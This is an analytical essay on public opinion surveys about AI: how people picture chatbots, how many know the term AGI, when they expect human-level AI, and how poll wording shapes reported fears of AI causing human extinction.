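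Interviews can show how people picture a chatbot without asking them to choose from set answers. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about how products such as ChatGPT and Gemini work together with the services around them. They identified four mental models, the simplified pictures people use to predict what a system will do. The models differed in the chatbot's role among these services. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of third-party products such as ChatGPT than of first-party ones such as Gemini, which is part of Google's own services. They also trusted third-party products more and had fewer concerns about them.

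This supports the idea that a simple picture encourages trust. But it compares two kinds of product, and people may trust OpenAI and Google differently for other reasons. The study was also about privacy, and a person can be wrong about where a chatbot sends their data but still know how it writes. With 21 participants, the study cannot show how common any of the four mental models is. It is also unclear how far such studies can be combined. The programme of a research workshop, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), lists as an open question whether researchers can meaningfully compare the mental models they elicit, even within one study.

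### What comes to mind at the word "AI"

In the February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults to name, in a few words, "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". Researchers sorted the replies into categories.

| First type of AI named | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and LLMs | 6% |
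| Internet and technology generally | 4% |
| Negative views of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Thirteen smaller categories | 2% or less each |
| Other | 16% |
| No answer | 8% |

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) counts replies that named a brand as chatbots, and films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as science fiction. Even with generative AI and LLMs added to chatbots, only 35% of Americans thought first of something close to ChatGPT. No other single answer was nearly as common, and replies that fitted no category were twice as common as robots. Americans therefore often have different things in mind when they use the term "AI".

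The question asked for a "type" of AI, which probably steered people towards products. Someone whose first thought was that machines will take over would have had to rephrase it as a type, although 4% gave a negative opinion anyway. The question also recorded only people's first thought. Fewer than 0.5% thought first of driverless cars, yet more than nine in ten Britons had said they knew of them when NatCen named them as a use of AI. Similarly, more people are familiar with the idea of a dangerous machine than the 8% who mentioned robots and science fiction.

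Pew listed categories as small as AI agents, also under 0.5%, but none for AGI or superintelligence. Very few people can have named either, unless Pew counted their replies under "other" or with answers about robots. Only 3% thought of search engines, though 45% had told Searchlight and Tavern that a chatbot looks up its answers. Most people who give that explanation evidently don't think of AI as a kind of search engine. They may have had no explanation in mind until the quiz asked them to choose one.

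### From a lookup machine to AGI

A four-step argument leads from the quiz to the conclusion that much of the public cannot follow claims about AGI, but the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. The argument is that people who think AI only fetches stored answers should find warnings about AGI baffling or absurd, because such a machine could never outwit the people who stored the answers.

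| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Many people say that a chatbot looks up stored answers | Measured, with one multiple-choice question |
| They apply this picture to AI in general | Mostly assumed; few people think of search engines first |
| They therefore think AI cannot go beyond what people put into it | Reasoning |
| They therefore cannot follow, or will reject, claims about AGI | Reasoning |

This reasoning has some merit. Part of the case for AGI risk is that developers train systems without being able to choose their goals precisely. This makes little sense to someone who thinks that programmers wrote the rules, because a programmer could find and delete a bad rule. That belief, which 33% chose on the question about learning, may be a bigger obstacle to understanding AGI risk than the database answer, which 45% chose. A person could believe that a chatbot looks up facts and still understand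 that its behaviour comes from training.

Warnings about AGI concern future machines, so people can understand them without knowing how current chatbots work. People can likewise understand a warning that an aircraft might crash without knowing how a jet engine works. Answering the quiz correctly also does not reliably lead to concern about AGI, since some people who know that chatbots predict the next word dismiss them as glorified autocomplete for that reason.

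Many chatbot users also seem to see chatbots as intelligent. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) surveyed 500 American users of LLMs and found that 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves. If 44% of users also believe that chatbots look up answers in a database, as in the Searchlight and Tavern sample, the two groups need not overlap, because they add up to less than 100%. But they would have to be almost entirely separate if people who believe this could not also see a chatbot as smarter than themselves.

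A poor understanding of chatbots may sometimes increase fear of AI. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. Users with a background in computer science, or long experience of LLMs, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, found it uncanny and came away with a general fear of AI. These novices readily imagined a machine with a will of its own, but their fear did not amount to an understanding of AGI risk.

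The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. In November 2024 they recruited 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI and randomly assigned them to watch one of three short videos or none. One video explained how an LLM generates text, another presented LLMs as tools, and the third presented them as companions. Participants then rated how far LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

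The companion video raised these ratings. The explanation of the machinery and the video about tools did not detectably change them, but both affected other attitudes to LLMs. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and again found that only the companion video changed beliefs about mental capacities. This time they also tested how participants used an LLM's answers to factual questions. Those who had seen the machinery explained were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

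An accurate explanation therefore made people somewhat better at handling a chatbot's output but barely changed their ideas about its mind. If correcting the belief that chatbots look up answers were the key to understanding AGI, we might have expected at least the ratings for intentions to change. But the first experiment was designed to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed smaller ones. Attributing intentions to today's LLMs is also different from understanding an argument about future systems.

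To test the inference itself, researchers could record how participants think a chatbot works, explain training to a random half of them, and then give everyone the same short argument about AGI, with questions about its content. If believing that a chatbot looks up its answers makes the argument harder to understand, participants who began with that belief should misunderstand it more often, and the explanation should reduce their mistakes. Researchers would also need to ask separately whether participants found the argument convincing, since a person can understand it and still think it wrong.

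## How many people know the term AGI and expect AGI to arrive

People who don't recognise the term AGI are less likely to notice news about it. In April 2023 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,203 American adults online. One question began "How much have you seen, read or heard about artificial general intelligence". Morning Consult then defined this as a machine's ability to do any task a human can, and described it as a more advanced form of AI. The full results are in Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023).

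| Group | A lot | Some | Not much | Nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 41% | 22% | 18% |
| Men | 28% | 42% | 19% | 11% |
| Women | 9% | 41% | 25% | 25% |
| Aged 18–34 | 23% | 44% | 15% | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 9% | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| No bachelor's degree | 12% | 41% | 24% | 24% |
| Postgraduate degree | 43% | 37% | 13% | 7% |
| Used AI at least weekly | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
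| Had not used AI in the past month | 7% | 40% | 27% | 26% |

In its own article on the survey, Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, the company combined the first two answers and reported that 3 in 5 adults had seen, read or heard at least something about AGI. On the same basis, 2 in 5 were aware of the "AI singularity", which the survey defined as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence. (The article also states that two-thirds of adults had never used AI tools, but the question covered only the past month.)

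### Why three in five is too high

In Morning Consult's April 2023 poll, 82% of respondents claimed to have heard at least a little about AGI. In February 2024, Pew found that 66% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. It is hard to believe that AGI was better known than ChatGPT was ten months later. Pew used a probability sample and Morning Consult does not describe a random draw, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

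The definition in the question is a more likely cause. Someone who has never heard the term but has seen *The Terminator* can read that AGI means a machine that can do anything a human can, and truthfully answer "some". About 40% chose this answer in nearly every group, including people who used AI every week and people who had not used it for a month. A general shift towards higher answers could also produce this pattern, since as many people may move into a middle category as out of it. But "some" is a natural choice for anyone who finds the idea familiar and can't remember whether they have heard its name.

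If people who did not know the term claimed to know it at the 12% rate Ipsos found for its invented politician, the true share would be about 53%. But Ipsos gave respondents no description that might seem familiar, so the rate of false claims could be higher for AGI. If only a fifth of Americans really knew the term, about half of the rest would have had to claim that they did (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.49 = 0.59). That is possible, given that 47% of people who had not used AI in the past month said they had heard a lot or some about AGI. The survey is therefore about as consistent with a true figure of 20% as with one of 50%.

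Some of the "a lot" answers also look doubtful. Of the 235 respondents who belonged to non-Christian religions, 52% said they had heard a lot about AGI. They made up 11% of the sample but gave 31% of the "a lot" answers, and they were 40% of the people who said they used AI several times a day. Part of the difference may be real if these respondents were younger or better educated than average, but bogus respondents may also be overrepresented in such a small group. Excluding the group lowers the "a lot" share from 18% to 14%, but lowers the combined figure only from 59% to 57%.

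The survey is also old. It took place in 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and awareness of chatbots has risen a good deal since then. Awareness of AGI has probably risen too, but this survey cannot show by how much.

### Asking what the letters stand for

A stricter test is to ask people what "AGI" stands for without giving them a definition. *My hobby* (2026), a blog post about home-made polling, describes an attempt at NeurIPS, a large annual AI research conference, in late 2024. The blogger had told friends that half the people there would not know what AGI was. The blogger then stopped people in the conference hall, asked for help settling a bet, and asked whether they knew what AGI stood for. Anyone who said yes had to give the full term.

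Of the 38 people who answered, 24 got it right, or 63%. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

The sample of 38 people is too small for a precise estimate. The margin of error at the 95% level is 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 38), or about 15 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. The survey is therefore consistent with the blogger's original guess of one half, but it would also be consistent with a guess of three-quarters. Even this range assumes a random sample, whereas the blogger approached whoever was walking past. A repeat at NeurIPS 2025 had 115 respondents, which would reduce the margin to about 9 points if the share stayed the same, but the text of the post doesn't give the new percentage.

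The question also tested whether attendees knew the abbreviation. A researcher who had read about "artificial general intelligence" in full might not recognize "AGI" when a stranger said it in a corridor, especially if English was not their first language. Some researchers who know the term regard it as hype and may not have wanted to engage with the question. In either case, 63% would understate how many attendees had heard of AGI.

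The two surveys are not credible evidence that ordinary Americans in 2023 (59%) knew about AGI almost as well as people at an AI conference in 2024 (63%), because the questions differed. Morning Consult gave people the meaning of AGI and asked whether they were familiar with it, while the blogger gave only the letters and asked what they stood for.

The blogger also asked people in the street the question and concluded that the share of Americans who could answer would "round down to 0%". The blogger gives no count, and says only that surveys of passers-by, such as people walking through Central Park in New York, were never large. If the blogger had asked 20 people and none had known, the true share could still have been as high as 14%, because at that share 20 random people would all fail to answer about 5% of the time (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05). The street results therefore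 suggest that few Americans can say what AGI stands for, but they don't show that practically none can.

For other questions the blogger paid an online polling service whose terms forbid customers to publish results under its name, so readers have to take the figures on trust. In these polls, 36% of Americans knew that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is an entrepreneur, and 5% thought he was a musician, an actor or a member of Congress. Only 7% knew who Geoffrey Hinton is, although he is one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI. Respondents had to say what Altman was known for, not just whether they had heard of him. The same format would work well for AGI, with several plausible meanings of the letters and an option for people who had never seen them.

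The share of Americans who know the term AGI is therefore probably well below the three in five who told Morning Consult they had heard something about it. I think it is more likely to be near a fifth than near a half, because so few people could say who Altman or Hinton was, but none of these surveys can establish that.

### Confidence in explaining AI

In March 2023, the polling company Public First asked adults in Britain and the United States how well they could explain AI. *What does the public think about AI? UK* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) found that 55% of 2,003 British adults polled online said they could explain what AI was. *What does the public think about AI? US* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) put the share at 51% of 2,052 American adults. These reports are separate from the review by Dreksler and colleagues, which has the same title.

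*What does the public think about AI? UK, 2024* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported that 31% of British adults were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked. This was much lower than the British figure from a year earlier, but the question was harder. Somebody who can say that AI means computers doing things that normally take human intelligence may have no idea how a model produces a sentence. Even fewer people were familiar with the range of AI terms that Public First went on to ask about.

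Many respondents in the 2024 poll thought AI models were good at maths and had perfect memories, but were bad at common sense and at sounding sympathetic. Public First pointed out that almost the opposite was true of chatbots at the time. The description fits ordinary computers fairly well, and people seem to have applied what they knew about computers to chatbots, much as others assumed that chatbots look up their answers.

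### When people expect human-level AI

Public First has also asked when AGI will arrive. In the 2024 poll, it asked when an AI, whether a program or a robot, was "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human", without using the term AGI.

| Poll | Thought it already existed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| UK, March 2023 | 21% | Median answer 2030–2039; 49% by the end of the 2030s |
| US, March 2023 | 28% | Median answer 2023–2029 |
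| UK, 2024 | 20% | 47% by the end of the 2030s |

The American report contradicts itself. Its summary gives the figures in the table, but a later chapter reports that 21% of Americans thought human-level AI already existed and that the median answer was 2030–2039. That chapter uses the same words and numbers as the British report, so the company probably copied the passage and forgot to update it. It did something similar with a question about schools, where the American summary repeats the British finding that 63% wanted to ban AI tools in exams, but the education chapter gives 55%. The 28% in the table is also consistent with another American result, that 29% thought the most advanced AI of the day was closest in intelligence to a human adult.

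Even if 28% is the right figure for the sample, it may be too high for the country. A third of Public First's American respondents said they had used ChatGPT, but Pew put the share at 18% four months later. People in the Public First sample were either more interested in new technology than most Americans or more likely to say yes. If people who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to think AI had caught up with humans, having too many of them in the sample would inflate the result.

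By human-level AI, many respondents meant something less demanding than AGI. When Public First asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, 47% of Americans said it would have to hold a conversation with a human. ChatGPT could already do that, so anyone who thought this was enough had good reason to say that human-level AI existed. Creativity came next, at 43%, followed by discovering a new scientific idea, at 40%. In Britain the most common answer, at 49%, was that the AI would have to feel emotions, which might not happen for a very long time. Two people who expect human-level AI in the same decade may therefore have quite different machines in mind.

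Only 12% of Americans and 13% of Britons said that an AI could never be as smart as a human. Even among people who thought AI was highly unlikely to cause human extinction, only 9% in the United States and 12% in Britain said one reason was that nobody would develop advanced AI in the next hundred years. The median British estimate of when human-level AI would arrive was two to three decades earlier than 2059, the median in an expert survey that Public First cited for comparison.

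Public First's *What does the public think about AI? US, 2025* reports that just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. In 2023 the median American answer was 2023–2029, so about half of those who gave a date must have chosen that period or said that human-level AI already existed. Whether expectations fell depends on whether the 21% includes people who thought AGI was already here. If it leaves them out, there may have been no fall, because subtracting the 28% who said this in 2023 from the half leaves about 22%, almost the same as in 2025. If it includes them, Americans became much more sceptical while AI was improving quickly. The first reading seems more plausible, particularly as British opinion barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

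### How people can date something they have never heard of

Most people can say when they expect AGI to arrive, even though most don't know what it is, because the pollster's description tells them enough to answer. Similarly, someone who has never heard of nuclear fusion could still say when they expect power stations to run on the process that powers the sun. They would think of how fast technology seems to move, perhaps remember something from the news, and choose a decade. A question about an AI "as smart as a human" is even easier, because the idea has been familiar from films and novels for generations.

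In Morning Consult's survey, seven in ten adults said that existing AI tools were capable of achieving AGI, although only 59% had heard a lot or some about it. At least 11% of adults must therefore have believed this after hearing little or nothing about AGI beforehand. Respondents had some information to go on, because the question mentioned that some technology companies had claimed to see signs of AGI in their systems, and that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those calling for a pause in AI development.

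Asking when something will happen also suggests that it will. In mid-2025 the blogger's online poll described superhuman AI and asked whether it would ever be possible, and only 25% of Americans said yes. That is far fewer than we would expect if only about one in eight thought AI could never match a human. Part of the gap is due to the higher standard, since a machine can equal people without being superhuman. Part may come from people who were unsure, who can easily decline to call something possible but may pick a middle decade when given a list of decades.

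When the blogger repeated the question about half a year later, the share had risen to 35%. According to a reader's comment under the LessWrong version of the post, *my hobby running deranged surveys*, these polls each sampled between 200 and 500 people. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 9 points with 200 people in each poll, or about 6 points with 500, so the rise is probably more than noise. It could still reflect a change in who answered, because the service uses an opt-in panel.

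People will also say whether they want something they don't expect. In another of the blogger's polls, 75% thought building superintelligent AI was a bad idea and 6% thought it was a good one. If at most 35% believed superhuman AI was possible, and respondents to the polls held similar views, then at least 40% opposed building it without being convinced that anyone could.

In Public First's polls, the share of Britons who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s was 49% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. Public First surveyed different people each time, so the share could have stayed this steady even if most respondents made up an answer on the spot and would have chosen another decade a week later. A pollster would have to ask the same people twice to find out whether their opinions were settled.

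Knowledge of the AI companies' plans is a better sign of whether people have followed the subject. In Public First's 2024 poll, 40% of British adults said they had been unaware that leading AI companies were trying to create a superintelligence. The true share is probably higher, because respondents learned the fact from the question and admitting ignorance is slightly embarrassing. Some of those who were unaware must still have given a date for human-level AI in the same survey.

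## Polls that ask directly about catastrophe

People can tell a pollster how much they fear that AI will kill everyone without having heard of AGI, just as they can put a date on human-level AI. Since April 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". They can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or "not sure". The question gives no time frame and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

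### Three years of the same question

YouGov first asked the question on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, reported the result from late 2024. The later figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for March 2025, a YouGov article (2025) for June, and YouGov's *AI* (2026).

| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
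|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | not reported | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

YouGov described the change from 37% to 43% during 2025 as an increase. Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points. Because the samples were separate, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which a 6-point rise only just exceeds. Published margins apply to a result of 50%, and they are slightly smaller for 37% and 43%, so the margin for the difference is closer to 5.5 points. YouGov also rounds its percentages, so the unrounded rise could have been anywhere from 5 to 7 points. On these two surveys alone, the rise was probably real, but it could have been chance.

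The surveys on either side make chance a much less likely explanation. The results from late 2024 and March 2025 average 36.5%, and those from June 2025 and spring 2026 average 44%. If the late 2024 survey also had a margin of error of 4 points, which is reasonable for its size, the margin for this 7.5-point difference is about 4 points. Concern about extinction therefore rose, but the surveys can't show whether it rose suddenly in spring 2025 or more gradually.

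These margins account for YouGov's weighting but not for the errors that come from using an opt-in panel. But YouGov used the same kind of panel throughout, so if its members are always a few points more worried than other Americans, most of that error cancels out when we compare years.

After the rise, about the same share of Americans worried that AI would end the human race as in the spring of 2023, even though AI had improved enormously in the three years between. The first survey came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the publicity may have pushed its figure up.

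Although worry about extinction has grown, the share of people who expect superhuman AI does not seem to have. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 60% to 54%. That fall is at the edge of the margin of error, but there was clearly no increase. The growing worry more closely matches the change in people's general opinion of AI. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% that June, and was 46% in spring 2026. Some people who have come to dislike AI in general may have become more likely to say yes to any bad outcome that a pollster mentions.

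Even when YouGov asked about extinction in spring 2026, only 18% of people were very concerned. For the 15 other possible harms in the poll, that share ranged from 37%, for AI reinforcing social biases, to 63%, for misleading fake video and audio. A decline in human oversight of decisions was near the top, at 57%. This could refer to losing control of a superintelligence, but respondents might just as well have been thinking of a bank that lets software reject loan applications.

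Liberals and conservatives have also moved apart. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the shares were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If moderates are in between, the share among all Americans is now between 44% and 61%. In another YouGov poll that month, opinions about AI did not closely follow party or age, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). That poll covered a much broader range of AI's effects, including those on jobs and medicine, so both findings could be right.

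### Why other polls give different shares

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults, and 53% thought it likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. That is 10 points above the June result from the same polling company. Other pollsters have reported higher figures still:

- Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in July and August 2025.
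- Public First polled 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico in mid-September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk, which adds up to 63%.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of that month, reports that 73% were concerned about future AI systems potentially threatening human survival.

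| Poll | What it asked about | Time frame | Answer options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | None | Very, somewhat, not very, not at all, not sure | 45% very or somewhat |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | Someday | Include very and somewhat likely | 53% very or somewhat |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | Risk of AI destroying humanity | None reported | Include almost certain, significant and moderate | 63% at least moderate |
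| Verasight, summer 2025 | Concern about AI dominating humans | None | Extremely, very, somewhat, not at all, unfamiliar with the topic | 69% at least somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | "Future" AI systems | Very, somewhat, not so, not at all | 73% very or somewhat |

Much of the spread in results comes from differences in what respondents had to believe. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, which would include a threat that people overcome. Verasight asked about domination, which would leave people alive.

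The answer options also affect the results. Verasight offered three options for people who were concerned and only one for people who were not, so anybody slightly worried had to choose "somewhat". Counting only those who were "very" or "extremely" concerned gives 41%, close to YouGov's 43% from a few weeks earlier. The polls also differ in how many people gave no opinion: 18% of YouGov's respondents in spring 2026 said they were not sure, but only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Excluding the unsure respondents raises YouGov's 45% to about 54% (45 divided by 83), which closes a third of the 28-point gap with Quinnipiac.

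News coverage may account for some of the rest. Quinnipiac published its poll after a series of warnings about AI agents acting outside their developers' control, and Public First conducted its survey while current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were in the headlines for warning that AI could kill everyone. But Verasight got 69% a year before any of this, so wording can produce a figure of that size without such coverage. And if YouGov's overall share for September 2026 is no higher than the 61% it found among liberals, the month of the survey can't explain at least 12 points of the gap with Quinnipiac.

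Asking about concern is also different from asking about likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity this century at 5% will say no if a pollster asks whether this is likely. She may well say yes if asked whether she is concerned about it, as most people would about a flight with a 5% chance of crashing. If she has to agree or disagree that AI could end humanity, she must agree, because 5% is not zero. Depending on the question, a newspaper could report her as unworried, worried or convinced of the danger, even though her opinion is the same.

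Some people also think a catastrophe is likely but aren't concerned about it. In April 2023, 62% of Americans told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Religious people may expect such an end without dreading it, or may think it is thousands of years away. The Yahoo/YouGov question allows the same kind of answer because it says "someday", and a person can think AI will probably destroy humanity in the year 5000 without worrying about it.

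For AI, though, asking about likelihood rather than concern made almost no difference in 2023, when YouGov asked the same people both questions. It found that 46% were concerned about a catastrophe and 44% thought one at least somewhat likely. Something else must explain most of the gap between the June and October polls of 2025, perhaps the word "someday" or the 30 or more questions about the economy, the government shutdown and other troubles that Yahoo/YouGov asked before those about AI. Likelihood questions don't always give high figures either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, about half the Yahoo/YouGov share.

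News reports often lose these distinctions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds of respondents to the Politico poll warned of a moderate risk, but only 26% chose "moderate" and the rest of that group thought the danger was greater. Reports also tend to leave out the conditions in a question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought significant harm to humanity very likely, but its question was about AI developed "without proper safeguards".

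### Which catastrophe people have in mind

Quinnipiac also asked whether respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose people while 33% chose AI agents. Even if all of that 33% were among the 73% who worried about human survival, at least 40% of Americans had that worry but did not see AI acting on its own as the bigger danger. Similarly, in the CBS News poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others.

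Polls on whether AI will "destroy humanity" probably overstate how many people fear AGI in particular, partly because they count people who use dramatic language about lesser harms. In YouGov's open-ended interviews in Britain, one man predicted that "it will all end in chaos", but he was talking about manipulated news and social media. He could easily have given a worried answer to an American pollster's question about catastrophe. In the same interviews, 32% of people raised misuse of AI, such as fraud and deepfakes. YouGov did not ask them directly about extinction, so the interviews can't show whether Britons are more or less worried than Americans.

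### Stopping AI, and who answers

In September 2025 a media outlet invited its readers to vote on what should happen to AI development. Of the 1,787 responses, 46% were for stopping immediately. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2 points, but that margin does not apply when people choose whether to take part. People who feel strongly about AI are more likely to respond, and nobody weighted the results to match the country's population. Opt-in panels have a milder version of this problem, because their members did not join in response to one article about AI and the pollster chooses which of them to invite.

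Polls of the general public suggest that far fewer people want a complete stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30% thought American companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Stopping until a safety evaluation is a weaker demand than stopping outright, and by then the public had heard much more about AI going wrong. The CBS News poll found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

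Politico's figure looks closer to the reader poll. In Politico's survey, 48% supported a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. But a pause is temporary, and a respondent gives up nothing by supporting one. Support for action also differed by party more than fear did in this poll. People who had voted on the left in 2024 supported a pause by 58% to 28%, while those who had voted on the right were almost evenly divided, by 44% to 40%. The two sides were closer on the danger itself, with 72% on the left and 61% on the right seeing at least a moderate risk. Only 13% of the left and 16% of the right did not know whether they wanted a pause. Since the overall figure was 22%, people outside these two groups must have been much less sure.

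### YouGov's check on its own question

When YouGov published its first result in April 2023, critics on social media and in the press objected to the questionnaire. YouGov had first asked respondents about AI overtaking human intelligence. It had then told them that technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked for their views on a pause. It asked about the end of the human race only after this, and never asked whether respondents thought that could happen.

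YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later, and described both polls in an article. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions. Respondents first said how likely humanity was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how much this concerned them. They then rated how likely AI and eight other possible causes were to end humanity. YouGov asked only those who had not called an AI catastrophe impossible how concerned they were about it.

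Eighteen percent were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%, the same as before. One in ten said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. YouGov added that Conjointly, another research company, had asked the same question and got similar results.

This is good evidence that mentioning "profound risks" did not create the first result. It is weaker evidence that wording in general doesn't matter, because YouGov kept the core of the question, including the word "concerned" and the reference to the end of the human race. The changes could also have cancelled each other out, since removing a frightening quotation should lower concern, but asking several questions about human extinction first might raise it. YouGov made these changes all at once, so the poll cannot separate their effects. The second survey also had a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could have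 missed a small effect.

YouGov did run a proper experiment on the question about a pause. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions:

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The technology leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
| Those fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. But each version went to only about 333 people, so a difference of less than about 7 points between two versions could be due to chance. YouGov had also used the second version in the first poll, where support was 69%. Within days, support for the same wording was 8 points lower. YouGov pointed out that the first poll had closely followed the open letter. The question's new position and the change from all adults to citizens may also have made a difference.

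### Do people make up their answers on the spot?

Some political scientists believe that people seldom have fully formed opinions before a poll asks for them. If so, a question about AI ending the human race may create the opinion it records. A respondent who has never thought about the subject may choose "somewhat concerned" just because extinction sounds bad.

In March 2025, 60% of Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people or already had. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll seven months later, 61% thought it likely that AI would continue to improve but "never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). The two statements contradict each other. Unless a large part of the public changed its mind and then changed it back (the YouGov share was still 54% in spring 2026), many people must have been willing to say "likely" to whichever statement they were shown.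 That habit would also inflate the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

People also report more concern when a pollster names a cause. In the second 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, and then 46% were concerned about AI ending it. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, since anyone who fears extinction by AI fears extinction. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a general one that includes it. In 2026 YouGov asked the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI that spring. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but we would expect noticeably more concern in response to the broader question, and neither comparison showed any more.

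In 2023, a quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes listed in the poll, so their concern was not specific to AI.

Those who think the polls measure something real can point to how well the same respondents told the causes apart.

| Possible cause of extinction, April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
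| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

Someone answering at random would not produce this order, which is roughly what we would expect from people who follow the news. Nuclear war was still the most common choice, at 55%, when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had Americans pick up to three likely causes of extinction. In the second 2023 poll 17% were not concerned about any of the nine, so plenty of people were willing to say no. Few respondents admit to finding the subject strange, either. Verasight let them answer that they were unfamiliar with the idea of AI dominating humans, and only 5% did. (The idea is familiar from films, so this tells us little about AGI.)

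Together with the unchanged 46%, this is fair evidence that Americans have a stable disposition to find AI threatening. They may still not have thought about extinction before the pollster raised it, because people who answer on the spot can produce stable results if they draw on the same films, headlines and general mood each time. The two views are therefore less opposed than they seem. A stable disposition explains why AI ranked above asteroids and below nuclear weapons, and why rearranging the questionnaire did not change the total. Contradictory statements can both win majorities, and the share who are worried can be 45% or 73% depending on the question, because people are answering on the spot.

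It is unclear whether young adults' greater concern about AI ending humanity has much to do with AI itself. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about this, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But nearly the same shares, 62% and 29%, were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. Age made no difference to concern about nuclear weapons or world war. It made about as much difference for asteroids and alien invasions as for AI, though, and young people are unlikely to have special knowledge of asteroids or aliens.

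The change among liberals since 2023 is better evidence of an opinion about AI itself. YouGov's figure for liberals rose by 19 points while its figure for conservatives stayed the same, so a general increase in gloom or a habit of agreeing with pollsters could explain the change only if it affected liberals alone. Liberals may have heard more about the danger, or they may have come to dislike the companies and politicians who promote AI and so found its dangers easier to believe.

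## What people mention and rank without being prompted

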